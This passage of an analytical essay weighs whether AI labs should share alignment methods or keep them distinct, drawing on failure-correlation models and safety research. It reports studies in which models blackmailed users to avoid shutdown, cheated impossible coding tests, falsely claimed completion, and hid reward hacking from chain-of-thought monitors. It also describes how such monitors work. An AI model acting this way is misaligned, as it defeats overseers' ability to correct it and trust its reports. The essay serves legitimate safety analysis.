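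Anthropic has released training data for research models, such as its deliberately flawed version of Llama. Outsiders can read Claude's constitution, but they can't see all the examples and rewards used to train Claude to follow it, and they can't repeat the training to find out which parts matter.

In 2023 Anthropic said it generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration, whatever the area of research, and has a formal review for difficult cases. The details of that review don't appear to be public.

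Anthropic has a clearer rule for its risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models. It can remove sensitive material from the public version. But if the report covers a highly capable model and the removed material would matter to a reasonable safety researcher, at least one outside reviewer must see a version with only legally necessary redactions. The reviewer also judges whether Anthropic had good reasons for what it removed from the public version. This review checks Anthropic's account of the risk but doesn't require the company to publish its training methods.

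Google, OpenAI and Meta all submitted reports on their own models for Stanford's transparency index, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Anthropic did not, so the index's researchers had to prepare one for it.

### OpenAI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less over time, but would make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. Its record roughly fits that prediction. It publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and research such as its study of the "toxic persona", but outsiders can't examine GPT-4o's internals.

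OpenAI has also described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. A powerful reasoning model reads each agent's conversation, including its chain of thought and actions, and alerts the company to anything that seems to go against the user's intentions or the company's rules. Another lab could build a similar monitor from this description, but an agent trained on the description might learn what the monitor flags.

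Some of OpenAI's most useful disclosures concern mistakes. It found that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought of some released models during training, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. It corrected the rewards and reported no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. Any lab can check its own training for the same mistake without knowing anything else about how OpenAI trains its models.

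OpenAI keeps more discretion over whether to warn the authorities. The Future of Life Institute found no written requirement for OpenAI to notify an outside body if a model exceeds the company's own threshold for unacceptable risk in testing.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has published almost as many safety papers as Anthropic, and one of the most detailed research plans. In that plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), its safety team described two lines of defence against misaligned AI. The first is to train the model to behave well. The second is to restrict and monitor it, so that people can prevent serious harm if the training fails.

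In December 2025 its interpretability team also shared a disappointment, explaining that it was giving up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks and would concentrate on partial methods that already help with practical problems. A lab about to begin the same project would want to know that.

Google DeepMind is the one large lab with a reported delay on publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had tightened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Alignment papers might not count as strategic, and any effect on safety research is hard to see in the publication counts. The lab published fewer safety papers each year from 2023 to 2025, but it published seven in the first five months of 2026.

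It also supports outside work through a fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. Recipients may get access to its models and research infrastructure, under agreements that could presumably limit what they reveal.

### Meta

Meta has done a lot for outside safety researchers while publishing little alignment research of its own. It released the weights of its Llama models (the internal numbers that determine how a model behaves) so that anyone could study and retrain the models. Anthropic did so, and later Jose and Stastny did too.

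But weights don't show how a company trained its model to behave or what it tried first. Stanford HAI describes both Meta and DeepSeek as quite opaque despite their open models. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models were inherently safer, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

In April 2026 Meta promised to publish a specification for each of its frontier systems and to report how well each system follows it. Each specification should cover matters such as honesty, whether the system accepts being shut down, and whether it tries to gain power by coercion. If Meta keeps both promises, outsiders will be able to compare its intentions with the results, though they still won't know which training methods produced those results.

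### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, has no papers on the list. It published a risk framework in August 2025, with numerical thresholds for a few dangers, but the Future of Life Institute found no public plan for monitoring its models during internal use and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI also didn't answer the 2026 survey, after answering earlier ones. It may well do alignment work that it doesn't describe, since a model that follows instructions as well as Grok needs some training of this kind.

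Safe Superintelligence is even harder to assess. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024, saying its first product would be a safe superintelligence. Neither index covers it. It does not appear to have published alignment papers, written principles for a model or test results, so outsiders have to judge it almost entirely by its name and its founders' statements. The company may have unusual freedom to try something different because it doesn't have to keep improving a chatbot that customers already use, but no public evidence shows that it has done so.

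### The leading Chinese labs

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai all release the weights of powerful models. DeepSeek has also released checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Researchers can use them to see when a behaviour first appears, which they can't do with a finished model.

All three publish much less about alignment itself. Alibaba has four papers on the list, and the Institute says it is more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. DeepSeek has no papers on the list and no public safety framework. In the Stanford index, Alibaba scored 26 out of 100 and DeepSeek 32, both below the average.

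Z.ai told the Institute in a survey that it has an internal strategy for existential risk but hasn't published it, and that much in the field is still uncertain. It endorsed the principle that models should reason in ways people can read. It also said it records how staff use its models, keeps those records for at least 30 days, and checks them for unusual activity. Without the survey, Z.ai would have appeared not to have considered any of these issues.

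These companies work under Chinese regulation, which gives them less reason to publish the voluntary frameworks that American companies produce. Comparisons based on these frameworks may make the companies look worse than they are. Neither index covers Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models.

### A secret method may not be a different one

A lab that keeps its methods secret stops other labs from copying them, but it can still copy theirs, so its secrecy doesn't guarantee variety. If Alder publishes its alignment methods and Birch publishes nothing, Birch's researchers can read Alder's papers and use whatever works. Both labs may then use the same method, with the same flaw, although Alder has learned nothing from Birch. Even if both stopped publishing tomorrow, they would already have read the same earlier research, and people would still move between them.

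Bostrom thought openness could make AI systems more alike. Labs that can use each other's code and algorithms have less need to invent their own, so their AIs may share a flaw in the methods meant to control them. But openness also lets more developers build advanced AI, and he was unsure whether it would increase or reduce variety overall.

An outsider can't tell whether a secretive lab has an original method, the usual one, or none at all. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has trouble telling whether a company that discloses little has anything more to disclose. Z.ai's internal strategy could be better than anything its competitors have published, or it could contain little beyond good intentions. Openness about research doesn't fully remove the problem. The Institute found no explicit public strategy from any of the nine companies for keeping human-level AI aligned or under control.

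A lab can reveal that its approach is unusual without revealing how it works. MIRI said publicly that it was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, but kept the technical details to itself. Readers couldn't judge whether the idea was good, but they knew it was fundamentally different from what the large AI companies were doing. A frontier lab could make a similar statement about its unpublished alignment work. Until it does, outsiders have no grounds for counting that work towards the variety of approaches in the industry.

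## Whether the danger is one lab failing or all labs failing together

Using different alignment methods makes it less likely that all labs fail, but may make it more likely that at least one does. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage one failure can do. If a single misaligned AI could kill most people, it would matter little that a competitor had built a sound one. If the sound AI could help people stop the misaligned one, that would be a good reason for labs to use different methods.

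### Weakest links and best shots

Economists have studied this problem in the theory of public goods, which usually assumes that everyone's contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983) described two other possibilities in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest contributor provides, as when many people try for a prize that would benefit them all and only one needs to succeed.

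Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the difference with a city under attack. If one wall protects the city, its safety may depend on the height of the wall's lowest point. If there are several walls, its safety depends only on the highest one. AI safety is a weakest-link good if any lab's failure would be a catastrophe, and a best-shot good if one lab with a sound method can protect everyone.

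A small example based on Varian's model can show how the two rules give labs different incentives. Suppose effort *x* leaves a probability e^(−*x*) of disaster, and avoiding the disaster is worth 10 to each of two labs, Alder and Birch. A lab that pays *c* for each unit of effort stops when 10e^(−*x*) = *c*, which leaves a *c*/10 probability of disaster. Let *c* be 1 for Alder, which is good at safety research, and 4 for Birch, which isn't.

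Under the weakest-link rule, Birch stops doing safety research once the probability of disaster has fallen to 40%. Alder stops there too, because any further effort would be wasted. If Alder gives Birch a method that halves Birch's costs, the probability falls to 20%, and Alder benefits even after the cost of its own extra research. Under the best-shot rule, Alder brings the probability down to 10% by itself and Birch does nothing. As long as Alder keeps doing its own research, making Birch's cheaper has no effect.

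Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall further short of what would be best for the group under the best-shot rule than under the weakest-link rule. So if one sound method would be enough to save everyone, labs are especially likely to spend too little on looking for it. This strengthens the case for public funding of unusual methods, which Dung and Mai suggest. But a company whose own model causes an accident may lose customers and face lawsuits, so it has some private reason to be safer than its most careless rival.

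### A model with four labs

A simple model shows what labs gain and lose when sharing makes their methods both better and more alike. Suppose that each of *n* labs has a method that fails with probability *p*. With probability *r*, all the labs share one fate, so that either every method fails or none does. Otherwise they fail independently. Then

probability that all fail = *rp* + (1 − *r*)*p*ⁿ,

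probability that at least one fails = *rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

A higher *r* means the labs are more alike, but each lab's method still fails with probability *p*. The labs' methods protect separate systems, unlike the safeguards in Dung and Mai's arithmetic.

If four labs work independently, with *p* = 0.2 and *r* = 0, all four fail 0.16% of the time and at least one fails 59% of the time. If sharing halves *p* to 0.1 and raises *r* to 0.5, all four fail 5% of the time, about 30 times as often, and at least one fails 22% of the time. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured either quantity for real alignment methods.

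Sharing is better here if any one lab's failure would be catastrophic, although a 22% risk of catastrophe would still be appalling. If the world can recover as long as one lab has a sound method, it is better to keep the labs' approaches separate.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) raises a third possibility, in which the first sufficiently powerful AI takes control of everything. Only the winner's method then matters, even if the runner-up could have aligned its own AI. If the winner is a typical lab, the risk is *p*, so sharing reduces it from 20% to 10% whatever the value of *r*. But the winner may not be typical, because a lab that neglects safety can move faster, as in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled.

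### When the answer changes

The table gives results for four labs under other assumptions.

| | *p* | *r* | All fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs stay apart | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16% | 59% |
| Labs share | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5% | 22% |
| Labs share, but their methods get no better | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10% | 40% |
| Labs stay apart, but are already somewhat alike | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6% | 47% |
| Labs stay apart, and most methods fail | 0.9 | 0 | 66% | 99.99% |
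| Labs share, and this halves a high failure rate | 0.45 | 0.5 | 25% | 68% |

If the danger is even one lab failing, similar labs are safer even when sharing doesn't improve their methods. The probability that at least one lab fails drops from 59% to 40%, because the failures more often happen together. With *r* at 0.5, sharing would increase this risk only if it raised *p* above about 0.35. That could happen, since a partial solution might make labs overconfident, but the harm would have to be large.

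If the fear is that all the labs will fail, the result depends heavily on how alike they are before they share anything. Setting *r* at 0 is unrealistic for companies that hire from the same universities and read the same papers. If *r* is already 0.25 or more, sharing does better on both counts, even though it raises *r* to 0.5. Unless *r* is very small or *p* is large, the probability that all the labs fail is roughly *rp*, so sharing that halves *p* lowers this probability if it less than doubles *r*.

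Variety also helps less when most methods are bad. If sharing halves *p* and raises *r* from 0 to 0.5, it lowers both the chance that at least one lab fails and the chance that all of them fail whenever *p* starts above about 0.64. A pessimist about today's methods may therefore have more reason to improve them than to keep them different, provided that sharing does improve them.

Increasing the number of separate labs from four to eight, with *p* still at 0.2, lowers the probability that all fail to about one in 390,000 but raises the probability that at least one fails to 83%. Some people compare each new AI project to drawing a ball from an urn that contains a few deadly balls. Their first choice would be to have fewer projects, whether or not the labs share their methods.

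### How long a lead lasts

One lab is more likely to decide everybody's future if it is far ahead, but leads are currently short. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports figures from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the top position changed hands 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

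Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If a level of capability is dangerous, several companies will probably reach it within a year, followed or joined by anyone who can download a model and afford to run it. A realistic calculation may therefore need to include more than four labs.

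Short leads make it less likely that the first lab wins, but they don't determine which of the other two cases applies. If Alder builds a dangerous AI, Birch may soon have a sound one of similar ability to oppose it. But several other labs may also soon build dangerous AIs after Alder builds a sound one.

The index covers models that outsiders can test, and a lab may be further ahead with a model it hasn't released. A lead could also come to matter more. If AI systems made research ten times faster, a seven-week lead would equal more than a year of progress at the old pace.

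Some people hope that a responsible lab could use such a lead to make AI safe for everyone. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* describes one way to do this, in which the lab sets AIs of roughly human ability to work on alignment before it builds anything much more capable. In the post's example, billions of copies run at 100 times human speed, so seven weeks would give each copy more than 13 years of working time. But experiments that train large models would still take days or weeks, and the lab would have to trust the AIs doing the work.

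### Whether a sound AI could contain an unsound one

The model can also cover cases between the two extremes. Suppose that when some labs fail and others don't, the sound AIs prevent a catastrophe with probability *k*, and that nothing prevents one when all the labs fail. The probability of catastrophe is then

*A* + (1 − *k*)(*B* − *A*),

where *A* is the probability that all the labs fail and *B* is the probability that at least one does. With the original numbers, separation is safer only if *k* is above about 0.88. Sound AIs would have to stop unsound ones nearly nine times in ten. If they succeeded half the time, the risk would be about 30% for separate labs and 14% for labs that shared. The formula treats one unsound AI as no harder to contain than three, which probably makes separation look slightly better than it is. Two or three of the four labs fail about 18% of the time if they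 stay apart, but less than 3% of the time if they share.

Containment might work because sound AIs could find and repair software weaknesses before a hostile one exploited them. An AI that wanted money and influence would also have to compete for them with others of similar ability, which could copy many of its strategies. The non-profit network that Bengio proposed in 2023 relies on this kind of balance. He presented it as a "Plan B" in case regulation failed, and thought the defences might need several governments to cooperate because computer viruses cross borders.

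But attackers may have an advantage that defenders can't remove, however intelligent they are. People can repair software in hours, but a new virus may spread around the world while they are still manufacturing a vaccine. An AI that doesn't care who gets hurt can also make threats that a sound one would refuse to make. A sound AI that obeys people can only act as fast and as wisely as they let it. If its owners don't understand its warning, or need a month to approve its plan, being as intelligent as the attacker won't be enough.

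Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, lists "destructive chaos from weak actors" among the catastrophic dangers. If a weak actor can cause a catastrophe, it matters less how many strong ones are well behaved. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. In the model, this means *p* is close to 1 and *k* is close to 0, so neither sharing nor separation helps much unless it leads to a very different method.

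*The IABIED statement is not literally true* disputes this, arguing that billions of fast AIs, each about as capable and benevolent as a good human colleague, could together count as a superintelligence without killing everyone, particularly if they checked each other's work. The author concedes that developers would probably not stop there, because more unified and more dangerous minds would be more efficient. A commenter objects that identical minds share the same blind spots, which is the problem of *r* within a single system.

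### Whether other labs would adopt a better method in time

A sound method at one lab can also protect people if the others adopt it before their own methods fail. Supporters of this idea say one lab could change what others consider possible. If Alder released a very capable AI that was safe and still made money, Birch could no longer credibly tell regulators that safety was impractical. Alder could also publish experiments showing that Birch's usual training produces deceptive models, which might persuade governments to act even if Birch did not.

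But a method that works may be the most valuable thing Alder owns, so Alder may not want to give it away. Even if it does, Birch has to believe that the method works. Very few people might be able to check a complicated technical argument about alignment, although others could rely on a government institute that had checked it. Customers may not put much pressure on Birch to adopt the method either. Many people have kept using capable models that sometimes lied to them, and an AI that only pretended to be aligned would give them few everyday reasons to switch.

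Past experience gives little reason to expect labs to adopt safety methods quickly. Inoculation prompting is easy to adopt, yet Anthropic is the only frontier lab known to use it. Birch would be slower to adopt a method that meant stopping for two months and losing its place to a competitor.

How long labs can keep trying different safety methods depends on how capable AI has become. When a current model deceives users or deletes files, its developer can usually withdraw it, and other labs can learn from the mistake. At that stage, variety is useful mainly because it may reveal which methods work. Once a single AI could cause irreversible harm, every lab that built one would need a method good enough for it, and a lab still experimenting with something worse would endanger everyone. Nobody knows when that point will come, or whether the best method will be obvious by then.

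Different dangers may also reach that point at different times. Varian notes that many systems mix the rules. One model that helps someone make a pandemic virus could cause a catastrophe even if every other model refuses, so there is a strong case for giving every developer the best safeguard available. If a model flatters its users, they can switch to one that doesn't, and labs can risk trying several remedies to see which works.

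## Whether the labs' methods have already converged

Keeping labs apart protects much less if their methods already tend to fail together. In the model with four labs, sharing did better on both measures once the labs were about a quarter of the way to always succeeding or failing together. Nobody has measured how close real labs are to that. But the labs have described how they train their models, and researchers have counted how often models from different companies make the same mistakes. The evidence suggests the largest labs are already fairly alike, partly because they shared research and partly for reasons that secrecy would not have changed.

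### How RLHF spread

RLHF in its modern form came from two labs working together. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, described it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game and asked which clip was better. They then fitted a reward model to the answers. If the reward model gives the two clips total rewards of *R*₁ and *R*₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

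e^(*R*₁) / (e^(*R*₁) + e^(*R*₂)).

If two clips have predicted rewards of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73%. If people almost always choose the first clip, fitting the reward model to their choices widens the gap between the two rewards. Meanwhile, the robot learns to do whatever earns a high predicted reward. It learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code, from about 900 comparisons that took one person less than an hour.

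OpenAI then applied the method to text. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The same year, Anthropic published its own version, DeepMind used the method for a chatbot called Sparrow, and OpenAI released ChatGPT. Meta followed in 2023 with a chat version of Llama 2 that was trained on more than 1.4 million human comparisons.

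Researchers moved between the labs, as well as papers. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic. Jan Leike, another co-author, went from DeepMind to OpenAI and later to Anthropic. This is among the clearest cases of sharing making labs alike. Labs working separately would still have needed a way to turn a program that predicts text into a helpful assistant, and some might well have thought of asking people for ratings. But they probably wouldn't all have settled, within a few years, on having people compare pairs of answers and training a reward model on their choices.

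In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that five assistants trained with this method, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. The ratings used in training were probably part of the cause, because both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one that didn't. The existing ratings that the researchers analysed came from Anthropic, so the study doesn't show whether raters at OpenAI and Meta rewarded agreement too.

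The labs have since changed their methods at about the same time. In July 2025, the joint paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* described training on text followed by RLHF as the "previous paradigm". Labs still use human ratings, but they now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning that rewards a model for getting the right result, such as writing a program that passes its tests.

Sharing contributed much less to this second convergence. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, but it did not publish the details or the model's raw reasoning. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later and published its method. Knowing that the approach worked, and roughly what it was, seems to have been enough for a capable competitor. If competitors can reproduce a successful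 approach that quickly, secrecy keeps labs' methods different for only a few months.

### How the labs train their models now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all start with a model trained to predict text and then adjust how it behaves. They differ mainly in what they want the model to learn from the adjustment.

Anthropic rewrote its constitution for Claude in January 2026. The document mostly explains values and the reasons for them, with a short list of things Claude must never do. Anthropic prefers to cultivate good judgement because it expects reasons to carry over to new situations better than bare rules. Claude uses the constitution to produce training material, including conversations where it is relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers.

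OpenAI's Model Spec reads more like a legal code. Its chain of command puts OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product, then the user's. For safety rules, OpenAI uses a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches its reasoning models to consider the company's policies before they answer a risky request. First, a model receives a request and the relevant policy, and writes out reasoning that applies the policy, followed by an answer. OpenAI then removes the policy from the request and trains on the reasoning and answer, so that the model learns to recall the policy without being shown it. In a second stage, another model that has the policy scores new answers, and reinforcement learning favours high-scoring answers.

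Google has published less about the principles behind Gemini's training, but a good deal about which stages of training matter. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind traced most of Gemini's safety properties to the original training on text and to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Reinforcement learning contributed less. They measured how often the model refused harmless requests that looked harmful and how often it answered harmful ones. They also asked it to speed up an algorithm, timed by a script it couldn't edit, and counted how often it cheated. Another lab's models may get the same properties from a different stage.

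Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists further protections, such as safeguards that operate while the model is in use, monitoring after launch, and AI control, which means restricting and watching a model in case its training has failed.

These differences could cause the models to fail under different conditions. If a user asks for something that no rule covers, a model that has mainly learned rules may raise no objection, while one that has mainly learned values may object, or may reason its way to something worse. This is a reasonable guess, but no published test seems to compare the two approaches on otherwise similar models.

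The labs' methods are similar when compared using Dung and Mai's table. RLHF and AI feedback differ on only one of its seven conditions, and deliberative alignment resembles AI feedback because one model scores another against written rules. None of the three companies appears to rely on debate, iterated amplification or a Scientist AI to train its main products. The labs' methods therefore vary somewhat, but mostly within the group that Dung and Mai expect to fail together.

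The labs also report similar failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall their experiments from the year before, in which models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did this 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. Still, training at five companies failed to prevent blackmail in the same scenario. The new study adds cases in which frontier models sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

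Models from different labs also misreport their work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the companies' own figures. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such a task in 29% of samples. The tests differed, so the figures don't show which model is more honest, but training that rewards the appearance of success could plausibly produce both behaviors.

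One clear advantage of the similarity is that a finding at one lab is likely to be useful at the others. In December 2026 researchers from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a mathematical framework with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes the framework as a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Every lab that trains with reinforcement learning could use such a measurement, but a lab that had abandoned the technique would have gained much less.

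### Safety policies

The companies' written safety policies are more alike than their training methods. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found much the same structure in each. A company names some dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and sets a threshold for each. It promises to test for these capabilities, to protect the model's weights from theft, and to add safeguards before release if a model crosses a threshold. Many policies also describe conditions under which the company would stop deploying or developing a model.

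Sharing and agreement explain most of this. METR, under its earlier name, had promoted the idea, and Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would publish policies with thresholds of this kind by a set deadline, and those new to the subject had a template to copy.

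A policy sets out when a company must act, but usually not how it should make a model behave, so two labs could have nearly identical policies and very different alignment methods. The risk is that all the policies omit the same harm. A model that slowly made millions of people dependent on its advice, for example, might do a lot of harm without crossing a threshold for weapons or hacking, and then none of the policies would require a response. The common structure probably still did more good than harm, because several of the twelve companies would likely have had no policy without it.

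### The case of the written reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring is the best example of labs sharing a safety finding while depending on the same safeguard. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* had authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, all writing as individuals, and Ilya Sutskever was among its endorsers.

The paper gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning is worth reading. The first is that models sometimes need to write it out. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, which process each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, so they can do only so many steps of reasoning in one pass. To do more, a model has to write something down and read it back, much as a person does with long division. The second is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. It is harder for a model to avoid writing out its reasoning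 when it needs to than when it does so only by habit, so monitoring should work best on difficult tasks and could miss a harmful act that takes little thought.

The paper's main warning was about training that acts directly on a model's reasoning. OpenAI researchers had already found that penalising a model for writing about its plans to cheat could teach it to keep cheating without mentioning them. A lab might use such training with good intentions, for example to keep offensive remarks out of the reasoning, or by accident. Even training that acts only on final answers can affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same parts of the model produce both.

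The paper asked developers to measure how easy their models are to monitor, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. It did not ask labs to rule out training the reasoning, and it allowed that a lab might reasonably accept a model that was slightly harder to monitor if supervising the reasoning made it much better behaved.

They also asked developers to "converge on standardized evaluations" of monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) soon proposed measuring whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether it covers what someone would need to know. Any capable language model can score both with the right prompt, so every lab could easily adopt these measures. But the scoring model would have to notice what the reasoning leaves out, and the models that labs use for this may overlook similar things.

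In 2026 Google published an unusually clear example of the danger. It had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts act on a model's written reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking the reward became 61% rarer, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

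If the signs of hacking rose in proportion to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would be 126 at the end, and the number that the model did not mention would rise from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the training by how often the model wrote about hacking would have thought it was going well. In a similar run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so it is fairly likely that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often.

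*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Dragan also co-wrote the joint paper, so the warning reached someone with influence over Google's practice, and Google then gave other labs better evidence for it. But OpenAI has also found that it accidentally graded some models' reasoning. Labs can agree with the warning and still make this mistake, because a training system has many parts and one of them may pass the reasoning to a grader that should see only the answer.

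Restraint in training may not preserve the safeguard for long, either. Written reasoning is less useful to a monitor when a model can solve problems without writing anything or can control what its reasoning shows. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined both abilities. Models that were better at predicting text were also better at reasoning silently, and some changes to their design also improved silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over what they wrote. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. All the labs are trying to build models that predict text better, so they could all lose the safeguard without anyone breaking the agreement.

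In May 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute predicted that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. In December its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that visible reasoning was becoming a less reliable safeguard. The institute also says it is typical for one frontier model to monitor another's reasoning.

The case therefore shows that sharing worked, and also that several labs depend on models' written reasoning. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the documents in which it argues that a model is safe enough to train or use, and says it has so far relied partly on that reasoning. If models learned to reason silently, monitors at several companies would become less effective at about the same time.

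The joint paper probably did little to make labs depend on reading their models' reasoning. They read it because it is available, in English, and easy to read. Without talking to each other, they would still have used Transformers, taught their models to reason in words, and been tempted to rely on what they read. Some would also have penalised the reasoning without knowing the danger, so separation would have left the labs with the same safeguard and made it more likely that some of them ruined it.

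A stronger complaint is that a shared rule can discourage people from looking for alternatives. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that it may be feasible to preserve readable reasoning by training for it explicitly. A lab that strictly avoided all training on the reasoning would never try this. The method made models easier to monitor in several settings, including when their reasoning had already become less informative. Nobody yet knows whether the gains would survive further training or a model that tried to evade the monitor. The joint paper had warned that firm commitments to protect the reasoning in its current form might cause researchers to miss something better.

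The labs' models also differ in how soon the safeguard might fail. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what its reasoning shows better than any other current model, and Gemini models are generally better at this than OpenAI's. Nobody noticed when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro because no test for it existed yet. Running the same test on both labs' models later revealed the difference.

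### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure similarity more directly by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues did this with more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using results from two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time.

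Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Using a rival's model as a second opinion therefore helps least with the most capable models, where a lab would most want it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy. Two good models will agree often simply because both are usually right. If *a* is how often they agree and *x* is how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy, the similarity is

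(*a* − *x*) / (1 − *x*).

Suppose that two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.65

of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is about 0.42. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it can detect two models that hesitate between the same answers.

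Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. If one lab asks another lab's model to check its own, the check will therefore miss some mistakes that both models make. They also found that a model acting as a judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after allowing for how good those models were. When a weaker model taught a stronger one, the stronger model gained more if the two knew different things, so an industry with very similar models would lose some of that benefit.

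These studies are about exam questions and job applications. Two models that choose the same wrong answer in chemistry won't necessarily deceive people in the same circumstances. The 60% figure therefore can't be used to estimate the chance that all labs fail together, though it does make complete independence unlikely.

A newer study, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), compares the methods that AI agents choose and finds more mixed results. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied using the same data. Each agent did the task 20 times with no memory of earlier attempts. The researchers compared the agents' statistical analyses with those of 20 of the human teams on 174 choices, such as which countries to include.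 They measured the similarity of two analyses by dividing the number of choices they shared by the number that at least one of them had made, so identical analyses would score 1.

| Pair of analyses | Typical similarity |
|---|---|
| Codex and Codex | 0.70 |
| Claude Code and Codex | 0.55 |
| Two human analyses | about 0.45 |
| Claude Code and Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| Codex and human | 0.45 |
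| Claude Code and human | 0.38 |

Claude Code and Codex, agents from rival companies, made more similar choices than human researchers did. But Claude Code's analyses varied as much from one another as the humans' did, and it tried about three times as many analyses as Codex. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents matched or exceeded the humans' diversity of method. These findings are compatible because an agent can try many approaches and still favour the same ones as its competitor.

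The agents were least alike when the researchers gave them a bad instruction. When told to look for results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 attempts, up from two, although its statistical estimates hardly changed. Codex, given the same instruction, went only from three to five. Agents from different companies can therefore use fairly similar methods without sharing a failure, or share one despite using different methods.

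### Causes other than sharing

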